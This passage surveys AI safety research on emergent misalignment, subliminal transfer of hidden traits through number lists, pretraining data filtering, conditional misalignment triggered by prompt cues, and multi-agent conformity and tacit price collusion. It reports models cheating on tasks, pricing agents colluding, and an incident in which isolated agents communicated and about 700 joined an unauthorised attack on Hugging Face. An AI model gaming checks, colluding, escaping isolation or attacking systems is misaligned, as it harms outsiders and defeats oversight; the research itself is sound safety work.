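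OpenAI's *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that wrong advice about health, law, car maintenance and several other subjects caused more misalignment than insecure code did. Schreiber and Goldstein cite a study in which models became misaligned after learning to cheat on tasks, without any harmful content. The cheating programs that pass a correctness filter could therefore do damage out of proportion to their number.

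However, many models resist the effect. Schreiber and Goldstein fine-tuned 12 open models on insecure code and, separately, on secure code. Each model then completed 240 sentences three times, and another model graded the results. After training on secure code, DeepSeek-V3.1 completed "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would" with "end the friendship". After training on insecure code, it described hunting the person down with a gun. But only two of the 12 models gave significantly worse completions after insecure code than after secure code in both of two training runs, and three more did so in one run. The two models affected in both runs were among the largest, with 235 and 671 billion parameters, so the problem may be worse in larger models.

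### Traits hidden in numbers

Alex Cloud and colleagues made the second discovery, subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) describe the procedure in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*. The researchers tell a teacher model that it loves cats, then have it continue lists of three-digit numbers. A program discards every answer that contains anything except numbers and separators. The researchers then fine-tune a student model on the remaining answers, without telling it that it loves cats, and ask it for its favourite animal.

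MeteoWeb's *L'intelligenza artificiale e il contagio invisibile* (2026) reports that, in the original study, a student model trained on numbers from a version of GPT-4.1 that preferred owls chose the owl over 60 per cent of the time, compared with 12 per cent without that training. Harmful tendencies spread the same way. Students trained on numbers from misaligned teachers recommended violence and crime, even after the researchers removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666 and 911.

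A toy model with two parameters, *a* and *b*, shows how this can happen. Suppose the digits a model writes depend on *a* + *b*, its liking for owls depends on *b* alone, and both parameters start at 0. Fine-tuning makes the teacher like owls by raising *b* to 1, which also raises *a* + *b* to 1. A student that starts from the same values learns to write the teacher's digits by raising its own *a* + *b* to 1. Training adjusts both parameters equally, so the student ends with *a* = *b* = 0.5 and half the teacher's liking for owls. If the student were a different model, whose digits depended on *a* and a third parameter, *c*, learning the same digits would leave *b* at 0.

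Cloud and colleagues proved a general version of this for students that start with the same parameters as their teacher, and found no transfer between models that started with different parameters. This suggested using a teacher from another family as a precaution. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, tested this precaution on small models, mainly from the Pythia family. They compared each student with control students that had learned from a teacher without the preference. The table gives the share of runs in which a student's preference exceeded that of every control, and the median gain in those runs, in percentage points.

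| Teacher and student | Runs above every control | Median gain in those runs |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting parameters, different order of training data | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting parameters, same order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Different starting parameters and order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different architectures (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 |

Transfer can therefore occur between models that don't share a starting point, but it is far weaker. The median gains overstate transfer in the weaker cases because they exclude failed runs. Many of the strongest transfers between different Pythia models also came after training long enough to impair the student's command of language.

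The precaution works less well with on-policy distillation, which developers increasingly use. In this method, the student writes the text and learns from the probabilities that the teacher gives to each possible next token. Tang and colleagues found that a preference for bears passed from teacher to student in 26 of 30 pairs of different models. Removing every mention of bears from the text doesn't remove the preference from the training signal, because the teacher's probabilities carry it. When the researchers also excluded animal names from the training loss, transfer fell sharply, although some remained when teacher and student were the same model.

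Studies disagree about how easily the effect breaks down. Nief and colleagues found it when they used LoRA, a method that trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones unchanged, but not when they trained all the parameters. It also depended on the system prompt, the standing instruction at the start of a conversation. In one test, a student named the wolf in 50 per cent of its answers when it had the same system prompt as in training, but in only 13 per cent when it had none. The untrained model's rate was 9 per cent. Tang and colleagues, however, found transfer after training all the parameters of a small Pythia model, so LoRA alone doesn't explain the effect.

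### How filters look for harm

The filter that needs the least compute is a list of keywords. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) used one to remove knowledge related to biological weapons from pretraining text. A language model collected suspicious terms from 24,453 biology documents, and a program then kept every pretraining document that contained fewer than two of these terms. More than 91 per cent of the text passed this test. In the full version of the filter, a small classifier estimates the probability that each remaining document contains dangerous knowledge and discards the document if the estimate is above a threshold. Because the classifier processes so little of the text, it needed less than 1 per cent of the compute used to train the model.

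A classifier that does well on test documents may still filter pretraining data poorly. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) compared six ways of finding text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They had no labelled documents, so they used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to write harmful and harmless ones. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was also best at telling these apart, with an F1 score of 96, and a much smaller fine-tuned classifier scored 94. But when the researchers filtered real pretraining text with the small classifier and used Claude to check its decisions, the resulting model had slightly more knowledge of weapons than one trained on unfiltered text. Filtering with the small classifier alone worked better. Chen and colleagues suspect that real documents differ too much from the generated ones.

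Filters can also remove parts of documents. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) removed individual medical tokens from training data, using medicine as a stand-in for a dangerous subject. In models with 1.8 billion parameters, the filtering slowed learning in medicine by a factor of about 7,000, measured in compute. It was more effective in larger models.

Fine-tuning datasets are much smaller than pretraining datasets, so a developer can have a large model judge every example. The judge has to read the request as well as the answer, because code with a security flaw is a good answer when a teacher asks for an example of one. It also has to catch plausible mistakes. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* found that subtly wrong advice caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong advice, so the examples most likely to get past a judge are at least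 as harmful as the rest. Judging also fails when the examples contain nothing visibly wrong, as when a teacher model with a preference for owls passes it on through lists of numbers.

Developers can also filter training examples by how they register in the model's internal activity. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, describes persona vectors, which resemble the role vectors of Zeng and colleagues but represent traits such as malice. A program derives each vector from a description of the trait and can then measure how far a training example lies in that direction. If an answer in the dataset scores 2.5 for malice and the model's own answer to the same request scores 0.5, training on the dataset's answer will probably make the model more malicious, even if no single sentence looks harmful. Developers can discard such examples, or add the vector to the model's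 activity during training so that the model can fit the data without moving in that direction itself.

Persona vectors only detect traits that somebody thought to describe. It is unclear whether they would detect malice or a love of owls in lists of numbers. *Subliminal Steering* (2026) offers some hope for monitoring the student instead. When the researchers biased a teacher by adding a vector to its activity, part of that vector later appeared in the student's activity.

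Any filter will miss some harmful examples, and those examples can still do harm that ordinary tests don't detect. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on a mixture of insecure code and ordinary helpful answers. With 20 per cent insecure code, fewer than 0.4 per cent of the model's answers to the usual test questions were misaligned, but the rate was 22 per cent when a system prompt told it to format its answers as a Python string. They call this conditional misalignment, because the bad behaviour appears only when something in the prompt resembles the harmful training data.

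Some conditional misalignment remained when only 5 per cent of the examples contained insecure code. Suppose 2,000 of 10,000 examples are harmful, and a filter removes 80 per cent of the harmful ones and nothing else. The remaining 8,400 examples still include 400 harmful ones, or just under 5 per cent. A developer who ran only the usual tests would probably conclude that the filter had worked.

### Removing dangerous knowledge

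Filtering has been better at keeping dangerous knowledge out of models than at preventing undesirable character traits. O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens. Their strictest filter used only a keyword list and removed 8.4 per cent of the documents in the main stage of pretraining. They tested the models on WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions about harmless facts that indicate dangerous knowledge. Because always choosing the longest answer gets 46 per cent of its biology questions right, they also used a version in which the model never sees the options side by side. The models trained on filtered data did no better than chance on that version, and their scores on unrelated subjects did not fall.

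The filtered models also resisted attempts to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning, which anyone with a model's weights can do. Earlier safeguards usually failed within a few hundred steps of such training. The filtered models resisted 10,000 steps on 300 million tokens of relevant biology text, although they learned some of it. That isn't much computation for a determined attacker, but O'Brien and colleagues argue that collecting good training data may be a bigger obstacle, since WMDP and its accompanying texts cost over $200,000 to make.

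Anthropic's filter had a smaller effect. It reduced accuracy on WMDP from 33.7 to 30.8 per cent, where random guessing scores 25. Chen and colleagues describe this as a 33 per cent reduction because the model lost 2.9 points of its 8.7-point lead over chance. Its performance on general knowledge, code and prose did not fall significantly. But a model that starts so close to chance has little dangerous knowledge to lose, so the result is weak evidence of how the same filter would affect a much more capable model.

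A model trained on filtered data can still use the removed knowledge when someone supplies it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models answered them well when the prompt included the abstract. An agent that can search the web could find such text itself, although its user could find it too.

Fortune (2025) reports that OpenAI filtered hazardous biological knowledge from the pretraining data of its open-weight model, but companies publish few details about such filters. O'Brien worries that companies treat filtering as a complete solution. He expects aggressive filtering to stop working as models get better at reasoning about what they read in a prompt.

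### The case for leaving some of it in

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* that removing all toxic text can make a model harder to correct later. They pre-trained 1-billion-parameter models on a fixed amount of clean web text plus varying amounts of text from 4chan, a forum known for abuse, which made up between 0 and 25 per cent of the data. They then tried several ways of making the models less toxic. The table compares the clean model with the one trained on 10 per cent 4chan text. Toxicity is scored from 0 to 100, and a higher loss means the correction did more damage to the model's general ability to predict text.

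| Correction | Clean model: toxicity | Loss | 10% 4chan: toxicity | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 2.60 | 49.5 | 2.62 |
| Instruction in the prompt | 32.1 | 2.62 | 29.1 | 2.62 |
| Direct preference optimisation | 38.9 | 2.71 | 27.5 | 2.73 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 2.63 | 16.3 | 2.65 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.88 | 2.6 | 3.23 |

Steering shifts the model's activations away from a direction associated with toxicity. Strong steering harmed the model trained on 4chan text more than the model trained without it, so comparing them at the same strength is slightly unfair. But the 4chan model was less toxic with weak steering than the clean model was with strong steering, and the weak steering did far less damage.

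Li and colleagues attribute this to how a network stores rare concepts. A network has more concepts to represent than separate directions to store them in, so some must overlap. If toxicity is rare in the training data, its direction may overlap heavily with those of unrelated concepts, and suppressing toxicity then suppresses those concepts too. More examples give toxicity a more distinct direction. However, when 4chan posts made up more than 10 per cent of the training data, toxicity after steering rose again. The models were very small, and adding 4chan posts increased the total amount of training data, which could account for a little of the benefit.

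O'Brien and colleagues suggest how both results could be true. Toxicity is a tendency that a model can show without precise knowledge, and the model may need to recognise toxicity to avoid it. Facts about a virus are precise and come from a small share of documents, so a model that isn't trained on those documents can't state them. This is a hypothesis, but it fits the evidence from both studies. It also implies that filters for dangerous facts can be stricter than filters for toxic text.

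Even a filter that targets facts removes legitimate knowledge. Chen and colleagues found that filtering too aggressively did the most harm in ordinary chemistry and biology. O'Brien and colleagues report no loss in school and college biology, but they excluded virology and medical genetics questions from their tests of general ability because these overlap with what the filter is meant to remove. A virology student would probably find the filtered model less useful, but the study's results don't measure by how much.

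Models might also infer dangerous facts from harmless ones. A filter that checks documents one at a time will remove a text that states a dangerous conclusion but keep two others that together imply it. Models trained on facts from separate sources can sometimes combine them, and the largest recent models do so much more often than earlier ones. Neither filtering experiment tested for this, since WMDP mostly tests knowledge of individual facts and both experiments used models much weaker than today's. Anthropic acknowledges the related problem that some abilities with both good and bad uses may be too entangled with general knowledge for any method to separate cleanly.

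### When the model has already learned

A developer who discovers harmful data after pretraining would have to pretrain again without it, which is rarely affordable. Fine-tuning is cheaper to repeat, and stopping it sooner may be enough to prevent the harmful behaviour. Schreiber and Goldstein saved each model every few steps and looked for the last version that was not significantly more misaligned than its counterpart trained on secure code. In five of the seven runs that produced misalignment, that version had already learned at least 90 per cent of the task. Outsiders can't inspect GPT-4o's intermediate versions, but making its training steps much smaller removed about three quarters of the misalignment.

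These figures probably overstate the protection. A model can be somewhat misaligned without the difference being statistically significant. Under adversarial prompts, the early version of Qwen3-235B also behaved much like the fully trained one. The task was writing insecure code, so a model that kept most of its "task performance" had still largely learned to write insecure code.

Further training on good examples has the same weakness as dilution. Dubiński and colleagues gave misaligned models up to 10,000 examples of helpful and harmless conversation. The models could then pass the usual tests, but they still gave misaligned answers when the prompt contained cues related to code. Inoculation prompting is a third option for developers who can repeat the fine-tuning. It adds an instruction to the training examples that permits the bad behaviour, such as a statement that cheating is allowed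 on this task, so that the model is less likely to adopt a bad character in general. Schreiber and Goldstein cite a study in which this reduced misalignment in GPT-4.1-mini from about 20 to 3 per cent. But the instruction can later trigger the behaviour, and Dubiński and colleagues found that harmless instructions of a similar form could too, even ones with the opposite meaning. The problem was smaller when the model trained on its own answers or on examples that included reasoning.

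For dangerous knowledge, the main alternative to filtering is circuit breaking, which trains a finished model to scramble its internal activity whenever it processes text on the forbidden subject. O'Brien and colleagues found it about as effective as filtering in ordinary tests. But its protection soon wore off when they fine-tuned the model on Wikipedia articles unrelated to biology, while the filtered models were unaffected. A company that adapted a circuit-broken model to its own documents could accidentally remove the safeguard.

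Circuit breaking's one advantage was that it stopped models from using dangerous information in the prompt, which filtering can't do. Models with both safeguards resisted the widest range of attacks, but none withstood an attacker who fine-tuned the model and also supplied the information in the prompt.

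## What behaviour emerges only in groups, and can it be kept beneficial?

Filtering training data shapes what each model learns, but some behaviour appears only when models interact. This behaviour can be harmless, as when a group settles on a shared vocabulary that nobody chose for it. But discussion in a group can also lead models to abandon correct answers, and models that set prices can keep them high at customers' expense.

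### How a population settles on a convention

Researchers have long used the naming game to study how conventions form. *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024) applies it to populations of 24 copies of one language model. A program repeatedly pairs two agents at random, and each picks a letter from the same list of ten. Both gain 100 points if the letters match and lose 50 if they don't. Each agent sees the results of its own last five encounters, but its instructions never mention a population.

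With all four models tested, the whole population ended up using the same letter, usually within 15 rounds. Populations of 200 agents also reached agreement. This is emergence in the part-to-whole sense, but it doesn't require a language model. In an older mathematical model, simple agents remember words and keep only the last one that worked, and their success rate rises in much the same way.

More surprisingly, some letters won far more often than others, although equivalent letters should win equally often. This was partly because some agents favoured certain letters from the start. But when the choice was only between Q and M, the populations still favoured one letter even though no model showed a statistically significant preference on its first move.

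The bias came from how agents reacted to failed matches. After two mismatches in which it had tried both letters, a Llama 3.1 agent switched to M 85 per cent of the time if its latest partner had played M, but switched to Q only 45 per cent of the time if that partner had played Q. By the third encounter, agents chose M 56 per cent of the time, up from 51 per cent in the first.

A small imbalance like this can decide the outcome. Suppose each agent in a large population picks whichever letter most of its last three partners used. If 56.3 per cent of agents use M, the share rises to 59.4 per cent in the next round and passes 96 per cent after six. In a small population, Q can still win if chance favours it early on. Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025) found this pattern in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, where GPT-4o agents chose between the words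 "White" and "African". The smallest population shown settled on "African" in 63 per cent of runs, and the largest did so in every run.

Groups can reverse their members' preferences. A single Llama agent preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more tended to settle on "gay". The words had no meaning in the game, so these results don't show how a group would treat real people.

Flint Ashery and colleagues also added agents that always used the losing letter. The share of these agents needed to overturn an established convention ranged from 2 to 67 per cent, depending on the model and the letter. *Who Is the Influencer?* (2026) reports that when a population mixes models from one family, the stronger model's convention takes over.

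### Did the models just recognise the game?

Barrie and Törnberg (2025) object in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage* that the simulation's code narrows an agent's options to the last word that matched, which makes further matches likely whatever the model does. They also argue that the models were probably trained on descriptions of such games, and may be repeating a published result instead of organising themselves.

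To test the second objection, the researchers described the game to each of 14 models ten times and asked the model to identify it. Most models recognised it as a coordination game and said that players should repeat a choice that had worked. Fewer predicted that everyone would converge. In the published example, GPT-4.1 doesn't mention the naming game by name.

Flint Ashery and colleagues (2025), in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*, answer that every model they asked described the game as having a single opponent, whereas most papers on the naming game describe large populations. They add that repeating the first successful choice would leave different pairs stuck on different letters. They also argue that knowing the game does not explain why one letter prevails over another, or why some Llama 3.1 populations abandoned an established convention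 without outside pressure. They accept that contamination is a serious problem in this kind of research.

Both sides rely partly on models' answers to questions about the game, which may not reflect what determines their moves. The objection weakens any claim that reaching agreement is a discovery about language models, though the older mathematical model had already weakened that claim. The objection applies much less to collective bias, since there is no published result that M should beat Q.

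Leakage is more worrying when an experiment has a known outcome. *Machine Spirits* (2026) found that in a simulated asset market, OpenAI's o3 occasionally referred to the original research when explaining its price predictions. Barrie and Törnberg suggest testing models on a game that nobody has written about, which would be much more convincing.

### When agreement does harm

Copying others can cause errors when a question has a right answer, unlike in the naming game, where any letter is acceptable. Hussain and Nielbo (2026), in *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance–Receptivity Frontier*, had 23 open models answer questions alone, then told them that other models disagreed. The table shows the percentage of right answers that the models abandoned for their peers' wrong answer. MMLU covers general knowledge, GPQA covers hard science, and SimpleQA covers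 short facts without answer options.

| What the peers said | MMLU | GPQA | SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| One peer gave a wrong answer | 11.2 | 36.5 | 42.5 |
| Most gave a wrong answer, one the right answer | 15.3 | 46.0 | 54.9 |
| Four gave the same wrong answer | 22.8 | 54.8 | 71.0 |
| The same, claiming to be certain | 18.6 | 48.2 | 58.3 |
| The same, with a brief reason | 24.9 | 54.9 | 74.2 |

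Some of the abandoned answers were lucky guesses. But of the answers that a model had kept when one peer disagreed, it still abandoned 14.7 per cent on MMLU and 34.4 per cent on GPQA when faced with four wrong peers.

Conformity was unrelated to size among these models, which had 14 to 70 billion parameters. But *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026) includes smaller models, and finds that those with up to 4 billion parameters conformed 28 per cent of the time, compared with 7 per cent for those with at least 27 billion. The large models conformed less with each additional peer that gave the right answer, while the small ones mostly kept conforming until the wrong answer was close to losing its majority.

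Peers can also correct mistakes. Qu, Fu and Hu (2026), in *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct*, tested four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters with six simulated peers. When all six peers were right, the models corrected 51.5 per cent of their wrong answers, compared with 32.7 per cent when the peers were divided. When all six were wrong, the models abandoned 62.9 per cent of their right answers, compared with 15.6 per cent when the peers were divided.

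Qu and colleagues conclude that misleading a model is much easier than correcting it. But the size of that gap depends on the baseline, because when the peers were divided, three of the six already gave the right answer. With unanimous peers, the rates of misleading and correcting differ by only 11 points, and the questions that models first got wrong were probably harder. In both studies, the researchers wrote the peers' messages, so the results may not apply to live arguments between agents.

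Groups can also harm outsiders while serving their own members. For example, sellers coordinate tacitly when they keep prices above the competitive level without agreeing to. Suppose two shops each earn $10 a day at a high price and $5 at a low one. If one shop undercuts the other, it earns $15 that day, but its rival then cuts prices too and both earn $5 a day from then on. The first shop gains $5 once and loses $5 every day afterwards, so shops that expect retaliation may keep prices high.

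*Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) found that pricing agents in simulated markets quickly reached prices above the competitive level on their own. Concern about price wars was one cause, and seemingly harmless changes to the agents' instructions strongly affected prices. In *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024), agents chose how much of several goods to sell and divided the market between them. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) points out that most research on algorithmic collusion involves only two sellers, and that collusion is harder to sustain with more.

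The most serious case outside a simulation occurred in July 2026. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another during a test began to communicate, and that about 700 of them joined an unauthorised attack on another company, Hugging Face.

### Why testing one agent isn't enough

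Single-agent tests usually start with an empty memory, and in that state the agents showed no significant preference between Q and M. Their bias appeared only in response to histories that other agents had helped create.

In principle, a developer could present those histories to one agent. Flint and colleagues did this for a game with two words, recording how likely a model was to choose each word given every possible memory. They then used these probabilities to simulate whole populations, and the simulations closely matched live populations. The group's behaviour therefore follows from that of its members, provided one knows how they respond to every history they might encounter in the group.

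That is rarely practical. An agent that remembers up to five encounters can have 1,365 possible memories if there are two words to choose from, but over 10 billion if there are ten. Messages in ordinary language can't be listed at all. For most systems, the realistic test is to run the whole group at the size the developer intends to use, because a bias absent from a pair of agents may appear among six.

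*Who Leads and Who Collects* cites a similar result from real markets. In a study of German petrol stations, profit margins rose after both competitors in a local market adopted pricing software, but not after only one did. A regulator who tested one company's software against an ordinary competitor might have found nothing wrong. The study looked at pricing software in general, not language models.

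### Checking answers before merging them

A system can have an agent check each answer before the answers are combined. In the comparison by Kim, Gu and colleagues, teams with a central check amplified errors much less than teams without one. But a checker built from the same model as the other agents is likely to miss mistakes it would have made itself.

Suppose 20 of every 100 answers are wrong, and a checker catches 80 per cent of the errors it doesn't share. If it shares none of them, 4 wrong answers get through. If it shares half, 12 get through. Adding a second copy of the checker, and assuming the two miss unshared errors independently, would reduce the 4 to 0.8 but the 12 only to 10.4, because both copies miss the 10 shared errors. Using another company's model helps only partly, since models from different companies also make similar mistakes. A program that runs the code or looks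 up the fact provides evidence that the agents lack.

The checker may also conform, so it should work out its own answer before it sees how many agents agree. This is especially important if models defer more to their own kind, as the title of *LLMs Trust Their Own* suggests. Qu and colleagues recommend verifying peers' answers instead of simply combining them, but they did not test a separate checker.

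Instructions that tell agents to resist pressure can also make them reject useful corrections. Hussain and Nielbo tested five such instructions that required an immediate answer, and found this effect in all those that protected right answers. With Reflection, the strongest published method, models kept 7.9 percentage points more of their right answers on MMLU when peers were wrong, but accepted 15.3 points fewer corrections when peers were right.

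Whether Reflection is worthwhile depends on how often the peers are right. Suppose an agent answers 1,000 questions and gets 800 right. Its peers unanimously contradict 40 of the right answers and correct 100 of the wrong ones. At the measured rates, Reflection saves about 3 right answers but loses about 15 corrections.

Having the model reason through the question first was the only method that improved both resistance to wrong peers and acceptance of right ones. On MMLU subjects where models could reliably work out the answer, resistance rose by 7.2 points and acceptance by 9.6. This method also let the model write up to 2,048 tokens instead of answering with one. On GPQA and SimpleQA, it had the same trade-off as the other methods. Qu and colleagues found that step-by-step reasoning reduced harmful changes only when all the peers were wrong.

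### Agents that moderate one another

An early and more optimistic idea was that agents might develop norms that limit bad behaviour without a central check. Lai, Potter and colleagues (2024), in *Evolving AI Collectives Enhance Human Diversity and Enable Self-Regulation*, let ten agents based on Anthropic's Claude 2.1 choose whom to talk to over 30 rounds. Some of them then played a game in which two players each receive $100 and decide how much to put in a shared pot, which grows by 30 per cent and is split equally. A player who contributes a dollar therefore gets back 65 cents, and the partner also gets 65 cents.

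After playing someone who contributed nothing, agents without a shared history cut their average contribution from $72.50 to $34. Their next partners cut theirs from $80 to $27, so the selfishness spread. In two series of games with agents from the group, the first agent's contribution fell from $100 to about $80 in one series and $87 in the other, and the next partner's contribution did not fall significantly in either.

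This is weak evidence of self-regulation. Although the researchers ran each series 20 times, the same agent met the selfish player in both, so the result for direct contact depends on one agent's history. The agents they compared had also held either long, friendly conversations or none at all, so friendly text in the prompt might have had the same effect without a group. Lai and colleagues report that the conversations were relentlessly positive, even sycophantic.

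The agents also did not exclude or punish the selfish player. Agents that stay generous after meeting a selfish player limit the spread of selfishness, but they are also easier to exploit. An agent that contributes $80 to a partner who gives nothing gets back $52, and the partner gains $52. Lai and colleagues warn that a harmful agent at the centre of a group could do more damage than an outsider.

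### Limiting what agents read and learn from

Designers can also slow the spread of errors by limiting which agents read each other's answers. *Exploring the Topology and Memory of Consensus* (2026) runs a naming game among 16 agents, each linked to three others. If agents debated on such a network, one agent's mistake could reach at most three others in the first round and nine by the second. In a fully connected group, it could reach all 15 others in the first round. The sparser network would also reduce the number of answers the agents read per round from 240 to 48.

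The drawback of limiting communication is that right answers spread just as slowly. Limits also don't guarantee safety, since Qu and colleagues cite work in which confident but wrong minorities spread their answers through decentralised networks. *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* (2026) studies larger networks, but it too uses the naming game, where no answer is wrong. Such experiments can show how a convention spreads, but not how many right answers a limit would preserve. Any limit works only if agents have no other way to communicate.

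Group behaviour can outlast a conversation if developers train models on the transcripts. They could filter the transcripts first, but there seems to be little direct evidence of how well this prevents harmful group behaviour. Existing methods mostly select for success or agreement, which can make the behaviour worse. For example, multi-agent fine-tuning treats a critic that switches from a right answer to the majority's wrong one as having corrected itself, and trains it on that example. Selecting the most profitable transcripts would favour collusion, much as selecting programs that pass their tests can favour ones that pass without solving the task.

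Measuring conversation quality isn't enough to keep group behaviour beneficial. *CORE* (Pandey, Yang and colleagues, 2026) scores dialogues between pairs of small models for variety and lack of repetition. Casual conversations averaged 0.25, compared with 0.16 for cooperative ones and 0.15 for competitive ones. A filter based on this score could remove repetitive dialogues, but it would also favour casual conversations over cooperative ones, and it could keep harmful dialogues if they were varied.

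A better filter would check how the agents reached their result and reject transcripts where an agent abandoned a correct answer or sellers retaliated against a price cut. The first check needs an answer key, and the second needs a judge that can recognise retaliation. Even with both checks, a model trained on the transcripts could pick up traits that leave no visible sign in the text. In one case, a fondness for owls passed from one model to another through lists of numbers.
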